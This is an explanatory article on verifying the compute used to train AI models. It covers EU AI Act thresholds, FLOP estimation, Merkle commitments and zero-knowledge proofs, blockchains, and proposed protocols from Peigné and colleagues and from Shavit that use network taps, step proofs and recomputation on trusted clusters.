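# Verifying AI Training Compute with Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Blockchains

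## What must be verified, and the cryptographic tools for it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since 2023 lawmakers have used it to decide which models need closer oversight, partly because a developer can estimate it before training ends, and partly because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But the figure comes from the company that trained the model. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement "rests on self-reporting" because no technical method yet exists for checking a training run.

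Researchers have proposed several ways to replace the company's word with evidence. Many use cryptographic tools that prove facts about data without revealing the data, and some record the results on a public blockchain. In each proposal, the trainer is the company or state that runs the training (cryptographers say "prover"), and the verifier is the regulator, treaty body or rival state that wants to check the training.

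### Thresholds in law

The main compute threshold now in force is in the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The amendments of July 2026, which are included in the European Commission's online text, left this number unchanged. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Providers of models above the threshold must assess risks, test the models for dangerous abilities,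 secure them and report serious incidents, as Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains.

The trainer starts this process. *Article 52*, again in the European Commission's text, gives the provider of a model two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the condition or will meet it. If the Commission learns of a model it was not notified about, it may put the model in the class itself.

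Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These are binding demands for documents, and the Commission can fine providers for false or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model directly. But the trainer writes the documents, and tests on a finished model are a poor guide to how many operations its training took.

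The United States had a higher threshold for about fifteen months. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the government on AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A later order revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Executive Order 14409 (2026) addresses some of the same issues, but the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes its oversight of advanced models as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

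### Counting the operations

In guidelines of July 2025 the European Commission (2025) describes two ways for a trainer to estimate the figure. One starts from the model. For a large language model of the usual "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model, also called weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more.

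Meta's Llama 3 405B, a model of 2024 with openly published weights, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the old American one. Digital Magazin reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure.

The other method calculates compute C from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips N, the training time L in seconds, the peak speed H of one chip and the average share U of that peak which the chips achieved: C = N × L × H × U. For example, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, would take about 70 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

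The two formulas should agree, but one uses the parameter and token counts of a secret model and dataset, while the other uses the number of chips in a data center and the days they ran. A verifier could in principle learn some of the chip and time figures from outside, through sales records or inspections. Much of the disagreement about verification is over which set of figures to check and how to connect it to the other.

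Neither formula gives a precise number, and the Commission accepts any method that the provider believes to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, just above it.

The rules on what to count are harder for a verifier to check because they depend on what a computation was for. If a trainer uses one model to write 100 practice texts and keeps the best ten for training another, the compute for all 100 counts if the texts are not public. The guidelines exclude compute for tests that do not improve the model, for failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and for training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one. They also exclude the work of repeating intermediate calculations, which chips often do to save memory. Counting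 every operation in a data centre would therefore not produce the legal figure. Someone has to sort the operations by purpose, and at present the trainer does this.

### What a verifier may want to check

Total compute is the claim that current law cares about most, but it is not the only one that a regulator or a treaty partner might want evidence for. The candidates fall roughly into four kinds:

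- **Total compute.** The run used fewer than 10^25 FLOP.
- **Type of training.** The run was, say, ordinary training on text, and not reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hacking tasks.
- **Data filtering.** Every record in the training data went through a stated filter, for example one that removes dangerous biology.
- **Evaluation.** The trainer ran a stated test on this exact model, and the model got the score in the report.

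These are all claims about a run that the trainer has declared. None of them excludes a second run in another building.

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, sort such claims by stage of a model's life: collecting raw data, processing it into a training set, training, evaluation, use, and later removing data from the model. For each stage, they look for a cryptographic proof that it was carried out honestly. They also want proof that each stage's input is the previous stage's output, since a proof about a filtered dataset is worthless if the trainer used a different one. They found methods for several individual stages but no complete system linking them all, and the step from raw data to training set was one of the weak points.

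Cryptography is attractive here because it preserves confidentiality. Regulators want transparency, while companies want to protect their models and data, which are their main assets. Balan and colleagues see this tension as the reason to develop these proofs. A rival state would have even stronger reasons not to hand over its model weights.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

In a toy example, a trainer has eight text records, r1 to r8, and a rule forbids training on instructions for growing a certain pathogen. The trainer wants to convince a regulator that none of the records contains such instructions, without showing the records.

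A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, or 32 bytes. If the trainer changes one comma in r3, its hash changes completely. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than 256-bit numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, which the trainer may later reveal by opening the commitment. It must be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the trainer cannot later open it to different data. A bare hash is binding but does not hide well, because a regulator who suspected that r3 was a particular web page could hash that page and compare the results. Such guesses are feasible because much training data consists of public web pages. To prevent this,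 the trainer usually adds a long random string to r3 before hashing and keeps the string secret until it opens the commitment.

A real dataset may have billions of records, so the trainer publishes a Merkle root, a single 32-byte value that commits to all of them, instead of a separate commitment for each. With eight records, the trainer first makes a commitment for each, h1 to h8, then hashes these in pairs to get four values (h12, h34, h56 and h78). It hashes those in pairs to get two, h1234 and h5678, and hashes those two together to get the root. This takes seven hashes on top of the original eight.

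Now the regulator asks to see record 3. The trainer sends r3, its random string, and three other values: h4, h12 and h5678. The regulator computes h3 from the record and its string, and then works upwards:

```
h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result matches the published root, r3 was in the dataset when the trainer published that root. If the trainer had substituted a cleaner version of r3, h3 would change, and so would every hash above it, including the root. With a billion records, the trainer has to send 30 such values instead of three, which is less than a kilobyte.

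A correct opening shows that r3 is in the set, and the regulator can read r3 and see that it is clean, but the other seven remain unchecked.

### From spot checks to zero-knowledge proofs

The regulator can then pick records at random. This is a simple interactive proof, in which a verifier sends a prover unpredictable challenges and accepts or rejects the claim based on the answers. The trainer has to publish the root before it learns which record the regulator will pick, because otherwise it could build a dataset to suit the challenge.

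Balan and colleagues give the three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have, and the spot check does badly on two of them.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Spot checks are complete, since a trainer with eight clean records always passes.

*Soundness* means that a prover cannot get a false statement accepted except, in practice, with a stated small probability. If one record in eight is bad, a single random opening misses it seven times in eight. Sampling works better when cheating is widespread. If 1% of a very large dataset breaks the rule, 459 random openings catch at least one bad record with 99% probability, but the same number would almost certainly miss one bad record in a billion.

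*Zero knowledge* means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The spot check is not zero-knowledge, because every opening reveals a record.

Modern proof systems fix the soundness problem with algebra. SIGARCH's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, an introduction by computer architects at New York University, explains that these systems turn the record of a computation into polynomials and test whether the polynomials satisfy the right equations at a few random points. The toy case shows why a few points are enough. Suppose the filter outputs 0 for a clean record and 1 for a bad one, and a polynomial of degree at most seven is drawn through the eight results. If all the records are clean, the polynomial is zero everywhere. If any record is bad, the polynomial is zero at no more than seven points. Instead of opening every record, the regulator can ask for the polynomial's value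 at one point, picked at random from about 2^256 possibilities. If any record is bad, the chance that this value is zero is negligible.

A prover could cheat by committing to eight zeros without ever running the filter. Real systems prevent this by also writing each step of the filter's calculation on the committed records as equations between polynomials, and testing those at random points too. To keep the records secret, the prover mixes random values into the polynomials so that its answers reveal nothing about the data.

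The first of two refinements removes the conversation between prover and verifier. The prover hashes its own commitments and uses the result, which it cannot usefully steer, in place of the verifier's random choice. This produces a *non-interactive* proof, a single file that anyone can check at any time. However, soundness now holds only against a cheating prover with realistic computing power, because one with unlimited power could keep trying until it found a hash that let it cheat. Cryptographers call a proof with this weaker guarantee an "argument".

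The other refinement is the proof *of knowledge*, which shows that the prover has the data it claims exists. Anyone can prove by counting that two files with the same SHA-256 hash exist, but nobody can produce them. A regulator needs to know that the trainer has eight clean records behind its root, not just that such records could exist.

### SNARKs, STARKs and the zkVM

A proof is succinct if it is much shorter and quicker to check than the computation it proves. The two main families are SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) and STARKs (scalable transparent arguments of knowledge), which are called zkSNARKs and zkSTARKs when they are also zero-knowledge. SIGARCH puts the smallest zkSNARKs at 192 bytes, while zkSTARKs can run to several megabytes. But zkSTARKs are faster to produce and should resist attacks by quantum computers. They make their commitments with Merkle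 trees like the one above, while zkSNARKs mostly rely on the mathematics of elliptic curves. Producing either kind of proof takes far more computation than the original task.

STARKs are called "transparent" because their setup uses no secret numbers. Many SNARK systems need public numbers that a trusted party, or a group working jointly, generates from secret ones at the start, and anyone who kept the secret numbers could forge proofs. This may be a nuisance between a company and its national regulator, but two rival states would have to agree on who performs the setup before either could trust a proof. STARK proofs are larger, but that would hardly matter to the two states. SIGARCH judges zkSTARKs better suited to cases with few verifiers, which fits a treaty body but not a public blockchain.

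Engineers used to translate each computation into equations by hand. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, removes most of that work. It is a simulated computer whose developers have already written the equations for each instruction. The trainer gives it an ordinary program, and it outputs the program's result and a proof that it ran the program correctly. In the toy case, the program would read the eight records, check them against the published root, apply the filter and print "all clean". The regulator reads the public program and checks the proof without seeing any of the records. Peigné and colleagues want to use a zkVM for training itself, with built-in support for the number formats AI chips use.

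The regulator now knows only that this program, run on the data behind this root, printed "all clean". It does not know whether the filter recognises every dangerous text, and it needs another proof to establish that the trainer trained on these eight records and only on them. Balan and colleagues also found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs, so a regulator cannot cite one in a rule, as it could for digital signatures.

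### Blockchains, smart contracts and rollups

A blockchain is a list of records that many independent computers each keep in full. New records arrive in batches called blocks, and each block contains the hash of the one before. Altering an old record would change its block's hash and break the link to every later block, so the other computers would reject the altered copy. The computers follow a common procedure for agreeing on the next block, so no single one decides what goes in. If the trainer in the toy case posts its Merkle root on a blockchain on 1 March, it cannot claim in June that it had committed to a different dataset, and the regulator cannot remove the entry unnoticed.

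A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs the same way for everyone. It could contain the rule for checking the filter proof, so that anyone could submit a root with its proof and the contract would record "valid" or reject it. It might also issue a permit based on that result. The contract can use only the data people send to it and cannot directly check what happens in a data centre.

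Since every computer on the chain repeats the contract's work, space and computation there are expensive. A rollup is a way around this. It processes many records elsewhere and posts a compact summary on the chain. The two kinds differ in why anyone should believe the summary:

- A rollup with a *validity proof* posts a succinct proof that it did the processing correctly, and a contract on the chain checks the proof before accepting the summary. These rollups commonly go by the name of "ZK rollups", though many of them use the proofs for brevity and hide nothing.
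- A rollup with a *challenge period* (an "optimistic" rollup) posts the summary with no proof. The chain treats it as final if nobody demonstrates an error within a set time, often about a week. Its security depends on at least one honest party who watches, and who has the data with which to find a mistake.

That last condition sits awkwardly with training records, which the trainer wants to keep from almost everyone who might do the watching.

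### Three positions and five questions

One group of researchers wants the trainer to provide a cryptographic proof of the training, so that the verifier does not need to see the model or trust the trainer. Another group would have the verifier rerun samples of the declared training run on hardware it trusts, aided by monitored network cables and chips that can sign a statement of what they are running. A third proposal is to put proofs and permits on a public blockchain, so that no single government or company controls the record. Chips could then require a permit to keep working.

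Five questions divide them:

1. What does it cost to prove or to recheck a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more?
2. Does a valid proof about numbers show what the chips in the data centre did?
3. Can anyone write "safe" as a rule that a program can check?
4. What does a public blockchain add to an ordinary register in a regulator's office?
5. How would a verifier find a run that nobody declared, and who would then act?

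## The case for zero-knowledge proofs of training

Two rival states might both want to limit large training runs but refuse to sign an agreement unless each could check that the other was complying. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the same problem among companies, where a firm that has to follow a rule wants its rivals to follow it too. An ideal method would show each side that the other is following the rule while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025), argued that "trusted, visible, and confidential" ways to check claims about advanced AI could help limit escalation between states.

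Direct inspection fails this test because an inspector who can copy the weights has the model. Chips that report on their own work would avoid this problem, but Peigné and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the designs, and that an international agreement cannot depend on trust in one firm's supply chain. They also estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to design, certify and install. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier sees neither the weights nor the data, and can check the proof on its own computer with a program whose code is public. The difficulty of proving a false statement does not depend on which company's chips are used.

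Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons rely on declarations and inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any system for checking compliance. From this history, Peigné and colleagues conclude that an agreement on AI training will remain an option only if a way to verify training exists before negotiations start.

### A proposal from 2023

In 2023, readers of the online forum LessWrong discussed Yonadav Shavit's plan for catching forbidden training runs by inspecting chips. One reader suggested a cryptographic version. The trainer would hash the model's weights at intervals and run a verifiable delay function between these checkpoints. This function is a calculation that must be done one step at a time. Extra hardware does not speed it up much, but anyone can check the answer quickly. It would prove that a minimum time had passed between checkpoints,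 which would limit how fast anyone could train. A SNARK would then prove that a stated number of training operations had turned one checkpoint into the next.

Another reader replied that SNARK provers were many orders of magnitude slower than the computations they proved. This reader argued that a trainer who had to prove everything might as well use a 1990s processor, so the scheme would be no more useful than banning GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). The first reader accepted this but hoped that five to ten years of research would close the gap.

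Peigné and colleagues keep the hashed checkpoints and the proofs that link them, but they don't try to prove every operation. The trainer commits to the whole run, and the verifier then picks small parts of it for the trainer to prove. This is the spot check from the eight-record example, with a zero-knowledge proof in place of the opened record. They estimate that this method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training.

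### Commitments before training

The protocol starts with a training specification, a file that describes one complete training step in enough detail for a program to check it. In a step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, the software calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error (these numbers form the gradient), and a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the weights. The specification lists the size of every matrix multiplication, the number formats and rounding rules, the order in which the chips add numbers, the optimiser, and the way the machines exchange results. It also contains the seed for shuffling the data, so the specification and the dataset together determine which records go into each batch.

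The trainer keeps this file secret, because the design of a model is valuable in itself. It publishes one hash:

commitment = H( H(specification), R(initial weights), R(dataset), H(claims) )

Here H is a hash function and R is a Merkle root. The claims are the promises a regulator cares about, such as a maximum number of FLOP, a maximum number of steps, the type of training, or the hash of a data filter. The trainer publishes the limits themselves. Peigné and colleagues would put the commitment on a public ledger, though the proofs require only a copy that the trainer cannot alter.

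A single public program, the proof checker, works for every model. It takes the secret specification as input and rejects any operation that the specification format does not include. The verifier can therefore audit the program once and use it for both a small prototype and a trillion-parameter model.

### Records during training

The trainer first has to make the run repeatable to the last bit, because changing one bit changes a Merkle root. Ordinary GPU training is not this repeatable. Most numbers in training are floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh et al., 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two and then the 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which is rounded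 to −65,504 because the format cannot represent it, so the total is 0. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish, so the protocol requires software that fixes the order.

At every step, the GPUs also compute Merkle roots for six arrays of numbers in each layer of the model: the layer's input and output, and four arrays from attention, the mechanism by which each token uses information from other tokens. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so each step produces 756 roots. The trainer publishes these in a hash chain, which links each step to the one before as a blockchain links its blocks, so a later change to an old step would be detectable.

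All these records come from the trainer, who could invent a consistent set for a run that never took place. The protocol therefore also relies on a network tap, which fingerprints the traffic on the cables between machines. A later proof has to show that the trainer's records match the tap's. In the stronger version, the verifier owns and installs the tap. In the weaker one, a programmable network card already in the data centre fingerprints the traffic and signs the results. That would be quicker to deploy, but the verifier would again have to trust the card's maker. Neither version records traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

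The tap uses SHA-256, which runs fast enough on ordinary chips to keep up with the traffic but takes a lot of computation to prove inside a zkVM. The trainer builds its own roots with Poseidon, a hash function based on arithmetic that proof systems handle efficiently. When the verifier samples a number that travelled over the network, the proof checks that the same number is included under both roots.

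Two kinds of link connect the records. Within a step, the root of one layer's output must equal the root of the next layer's input. Between steps, the new weights must be the ones that the declared optimiser produces from the old weights and the gradient. The trainer repeats the second link from step to step to connect its initial weights to the finished model.

The trainer must also be able to reopen old steps. One copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, and Peigné and colleagues propose keeping the copies from the last 100 steps, which would take up about 81 terabytes. To answer a challenge about any step of a finished run, the trainer would have to keep every copy or rebuild the missing ones exactly from saved checkpoints.

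### Hint and verify

Peigné and colleagues show how a challenge works with a two-layer network on two machines. The following numbers are made up but follow their procedure. The first machine receives an input row (2, −1) and multiplies it by a column of weights (3, 4):

2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2

It then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, so the result is still 2. The machine sends this number to the second machine along with thousands of others, and the tap fingerprints the message.

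The verifier later picks this number for a challenge. The trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the calculation on a GPU, and gives the numbers to the zkVM together with the hashes that connect them to the published roots. These numbers are called hints, because the zkVM does not assume that they are correct. The proof checker confirms that:

1. The specification matches the hash in the original commitment.
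2. The row (2, −1) lies under the root for the layer's input.
3. The weights (3, 4) lie under the root for the weights at that step.
4. The multiplication gives 2, and this 2 lies under the root for the output.
5. ReLU turns 2 into 2, which lies under the root for the result.
6. The same 2 appears at the right place in the message that the tap fingerprinted.

The verifier receives a proof that all six checks passed, but does not see any of the numbers. If the trainer had really used the weights (3, 5), the machine would have computed and sent 1. A record containing 2 would then fail the last check, and a record containing 1 would fail the fourth.

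The GPU does the whole calculation at its normal speed, while the zkVM repeats the arithmetic only for the sampled entries. Peigné and colleagues estimate a saving of about five orders of magnitude compared with running the full step inside the zkVM. The same approach works for the backward half of a step, which computes the gradient, because that half also consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

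### Three proofs

The trainer produces the *genesis proof* once, before the main run. After the trainer publishes its commitment, the verifier picks random records from the dataset by number, and the trainer runs one full training step on them from the initial weights. The proof shows that these records belong to the committed dataset and that this first step followed the specification, but it does not cover later steps. The trainer cannot prepare the result in advance because it does not know which records the verifier will pick. The step also uses every part of the training software, so a specification that differs from the real code should fail here.

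*Step proofs* cover the run itself. The verifier names a step, an array within it and some random entries, and the trainer proves them as in the toy example. Before training, the verifier publishes a commitment to a secret random number that will determine the sample. It opens the commitment only after the trainer has finished its records and the verifier has signed the last link of the chain. The trainer therefore cannot confine its cheating to steps that nobody will check, and the verifier cannot choose a new sample after seeing the records. To allow checks during a run, the two sides can divide it into windows, each with its own secret number. If the trainer cannot open a sampled entry, the verifier must reject the run and may not draw another sample.

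Peigné and colleagues call the last kind an *ex-ante attestation*. It ties the claims in the original commitment to the step proofs, so each proof also shows that the run is still within its declared limits.

### The compute counter

For a compute limit, each step proof carries a public running total. If F(t) is the total after step t and f(t) is the compute for that step, the proof shows that

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), and F(t) ≤ declared limit

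The trainer cannot produce a valid proof for a step that takes the total over the limit. Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Peigné and colleagues use 100,000 steps as an example length for a run of this size, which makes f(t) about 3.8 × 10^20. Suppose the trainer declares a limit of 4 × 10^25:

| Step | Running total (FLOP) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.8 × 10^20 | Within the limit |
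| 10,000 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Within the limit |
| 26,316 | Just over 10^25 | Within the limit, but over the EU threshold |
| 100,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 | The planned run ends |
| 105,264 | Just over 4 × 10^25 | No valid proof possible |

A trainer that wanted to stay out of the EU's systemic-risk class could declare a limit of 10^25 instead. It would then have to stop after step 26,315.

The proof checker calculates f(t) from the specification. In one of the attention multiplications in Llama 3 405B, the GPUs multiply an array for 2,048 tokens, with 16,384 numbers per token, by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of weights. Each entry in the result takes 16,384 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole operation takes

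2 × 2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP

The backward half of the step adds two multiplications of the same size, consistent with the 6 in the European Commission's formula. The counter is therefore a checked version of the Commission's model-based estimate and doesn't require anyone to measure chip utilization.

To understate its compute, a trainer has to understate the size of its model, the amount of data or the number of steps. Peigné and colleagues describe a check for each. If the real weight matrices are wider than the specification declares, their Merkle tree has a different shape and an opening fails. If the model has extra layers, it no longer makes its predictions from the output of the last declared layer. If the trainer adds data, some batches contain records that are not under the dataset's root. If it runs extra steps, the tap records more rounds of communication than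 the chain has entries. Peigné and colleagues therefore expect a compute limit to need far fewer challenges than most other claims.

The trainer proves only the sampled steps, so the total depends on the samples to check the size of each step and on the tap to check the number of steps. The counter starts at zero regardless of any earlier training, and the basic protocol doesn't check that the initial weights are random rather than the product of an earlier run.

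The protocol can handle other claims in much the same way. To show that a run contained no reinforcement learning, the trainer proves a fact about the specification. To check a data filter, the zkVM applies a public classifier to randomly chosen records, and a statistical formula uses the result to bound the share of bad records in the whole dataset. A test score is not known in advance, so the trainer would prove it from the final weights after training.

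### The arithmetic that the chips really do

Earlier proof systems for AI work with different numbers than this protocol does. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the first step in proving any computation is to write it as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Arithmetic in a finite field is exact and gives the same sum in any order, whereas GPUs round, so the order of additions can change their results.

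Most earlier systems avoided this problem by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 1/256, for example, 0.5 becomes 128. The conversion changes the computation. At this scale 0.001 rounds to zero, whereas BF16, the 16-bit floating-point format common in AI training, stores it as roughly 0.0009995. Real systems use finer scales, but they still prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU ran. VeriLoRA, which Peigné and colleagues describe as the first system to prove a step of fine-tuning (a small adjustment of an existing model) on a language model, has this limitation. It handles models of up to 13 billion parameters.

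A small difference may be acceptable for a single answer from a finished model, but in training, each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Differences can therefore add up over 100,000 steps, and a fixed-point proof could end at weights the trainer never had. Peigné and colleagues therefore want the zkVM to check the GPU's own arithmetic. It would have built-in equations, called precompiles, for the operations in a training step. The most important one covers multiplying two BF16 numbers and adding the result to a 32-bit running total. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and checks that they follow the rules for multiplying, adding and rounding. For functions of a single BF16 number, such as ReLU, the zkVM can look up the answer in a table, since there are only 65,536 possible inputs.

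This choice rules out Freivalds' algorithm, a fast way to check a claimed matrix product C = A × B in exact arithmetic. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than computing the full product. If C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. With floating-point numbers, they can differ even when the GPU made no mistake, because the two sides add their numbers in different orders and so round differently. The protocol therefore samples individual entries instead. Peigné and colleagues list a test for floating-point matrices that needs less computation as one of their open problems.

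Other researchers instead change the model to suit the proof. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces a language model with a version that computes exactly in whole numbers, and proves its outputs bit for bit. On a standard set of texts, this version's most likely token matched the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two common benchmarks. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve also uses a whole-number model and keeps the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves responses from models in their native number formats, using a separate rounding rule for each operation.

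All three systems prove what a finished model produced, and none covers training. A company that sells access to a model can serve the whole-number version, so that the proof covers the model its customers use. The equivalent in training would be to use whole numbers from the start. Peigné and colleagues write that no leading model has been fully pre-trained in 8-bit integers, though Freivalds' algorithm would work directly if one were.

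Native arithmetic also poses a problem because chips round differently. Peigné and colleagues specify a precompile that adds products one at a time and rounds each result to the nearest number the format can hold. Badash and colleagues tested Nvidia's chips with carefully chosen numbers and found that the matrix units cut off the extra digits instead and add products in groups. The A100 (Ampere generation) adds eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while the H100 (Hopper generation) adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit of precision. A proof checker that used Peigné and colleagues' rounding rule would therefore reject honest work from an H100.

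The fix is to write a precompile for each type of chip, which is also on the list of open problems. The *Hawkeye* results suggest that this is feasible. Badash and colleagues worked out the rules for how a chip rounds by experiment, so a verifier would not have to trust the manufacturer's description of them. Simulators built from these rules matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. But the team tested only Nvidia chips and has not yet applied the method to a complete model.

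### What the verifier learns

| Item | What the verifier gets |
| --- | --- |
| Training specification | Its hash |
| Weights, gradients and intermediate results | Merkle roots |
| Training data | A Merkle root, and the result of any filter claim |
| Claims | The declared limits in full |
| The run | The number of steps, the training schedule, the running FLOP total, the sampled positions, and whether each proof passed |

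Peigné and colleagues accept that the length of the published records still reveals the model's number of layers, and that the amount of storage reveals its rough size. If the counter rises by 3.8 × 10^20 at every step, the verifier can also divide that figure by six to get the number of parameters times the number of tokens in a batch, though it learns neither number separately. A company would probably accept this, since regulators already ask for more information than this.

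The tap is a larger worry because it has to read the traffic to fingerprint it, and that traffic includes gradients and intermediate results. In their security analysis, Peigné and colleagues assume that the tap makes its fingerprints with a secret key the verifier doesn't have, so the verifier cannot guess at likely traffic and test the guess. They leave open what happens if someone breaks into the tap, or if the trainer and the tap work together. The protocol therefore depends on one piece of trusted hardware. The trainer has to trust that the tap leaks nothing, and the verifier has to trust that it records everything. A tap is at least simpler than an AI chip, and building one to a public design that both sides could inspect is one of the open problems.

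### From design to working system

The protocol covers only the pre-training of dense models such as Llama 3 405B. Peigné and colleagues start there because it is the simplest case, pre-training is the largest single block of compute, and every later version of a model descends from a pre-training run. But many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the network. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, uses around 32 billion of them per token. Each token's route is determined during training, so the specification cannot list it in advance, and the trainer would have to commit to every routing choice as it happened.

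Reinforcement learning needs a different extension, because the model generates the text it trains on. The trainer would have to commit to the random numbers used to generate each text, and also prove how it calculated the rewards. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule decides whether an answer is right. The protocol also does not yet cover runs that span several data centres. The researchers regard support for all of these cases as an addition that would leave the basic design intact.

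Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which from June 2026 means the middle of 2029, and they list 13 open problems. Three of these matter most for the schedule:

- **Repeatable attention.** The backward half of attention slows down considerably when software fixes the order of additions, and more so for long texts.
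- **Matching traffic to records.** Nvidia's software for moving data between GPUs splits and combines arrays in ways that depend on its settings, and no public standard describes the result. Until one does, a proof cannot find the right number in the tapped message.
- **Proving the backward half of a step.** No one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The target is a model with at least a million parameters, tiny by current standards.

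Peigné and colleagues call the last of these their highest-risk milestone, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

Work on the design continues. Peigné is at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a Paris non-profit that specialises in security and international coordination around advanced AI, according to makesense's *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab*. Later in 2026 Wang raised money for a postdoctoral position through Manifund (2026), a funding site. The project's first goal is to prove compute limits for pre-training. Wang plans to look for attacks on the protocols and to write them in Lean and Rocq, two languages in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Dimitris Kolonelos, who has a background in zero-knowledge proofs, has joined the group, and a separate team is to build prototypes.

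Wang writes in the Manifund proposal that the project is most likely to fail by finding only secure protocols with too much overhead, or low-overhead protocols that are open to attack. In that case, Wang would map the trade-off between overhead and security, and might be able to prove that some combinations are impossible.

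## The case for recomputation, network taps and trusted chips

A verifier can also check a training step by recomputation. The trainer hands over the data, the settings and the weights from before the step, and the verifier reruns the step on another machine and compares the results. This needs no new cryptography, but the other machine has to hold the weights and data that a zero-knowledge proof would have kept hidden. Researchers who favour this approach therefore spend much of their effort on who builds that machine, where it is kept and what information can leave it.

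### Snapshots, transcripts and a trusted cluster

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out the scheme that much of the later work builds on. Shavit assumes the trainer is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that would break a rule only if it could still appear to be keeping it. A good chance of getting caught is enough to deter such a trainer, so the verifier can rely on random checks.

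The scheme starts with the chip's firmware (its built-in control software), which pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the trainer's storage. The firmware also saves a hash of the copy where the trainer cannot change it. If the timing were predictable, the trainer could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot. A large model is spread over many chips, so one snapshot contains only a slice of it, but a slice has millions or billions of numbers, and nobody would arrive at the same numbers by chance.

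Meanwhile the trainer keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in the order of use, and full checkpoints of the weights. At first the verifier gets only hashes of these. When an inspector finds a snapshot hash on a chip, the trainer has to produce the transcript that explains it. The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and reruns the training between them. If W is the later checkpoint in the transcript and W′ is the result of the rerun, the segment passes when

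‖W − W′‖ < ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Shavit needs the tolerance because ordinary GPU training does not repeat exactly. Tolerance also gives a cheat some room, and by 2023 researchers had already forged transcripts that passed an early version of this test.

The rerun takes place on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The trainer loads the real files, and the cluster confirms that they match the earlier hashes. It then reruns the chosen segments, checks them against the rules and reports the result. The trainer has to commit to its transcript before it knows how the verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

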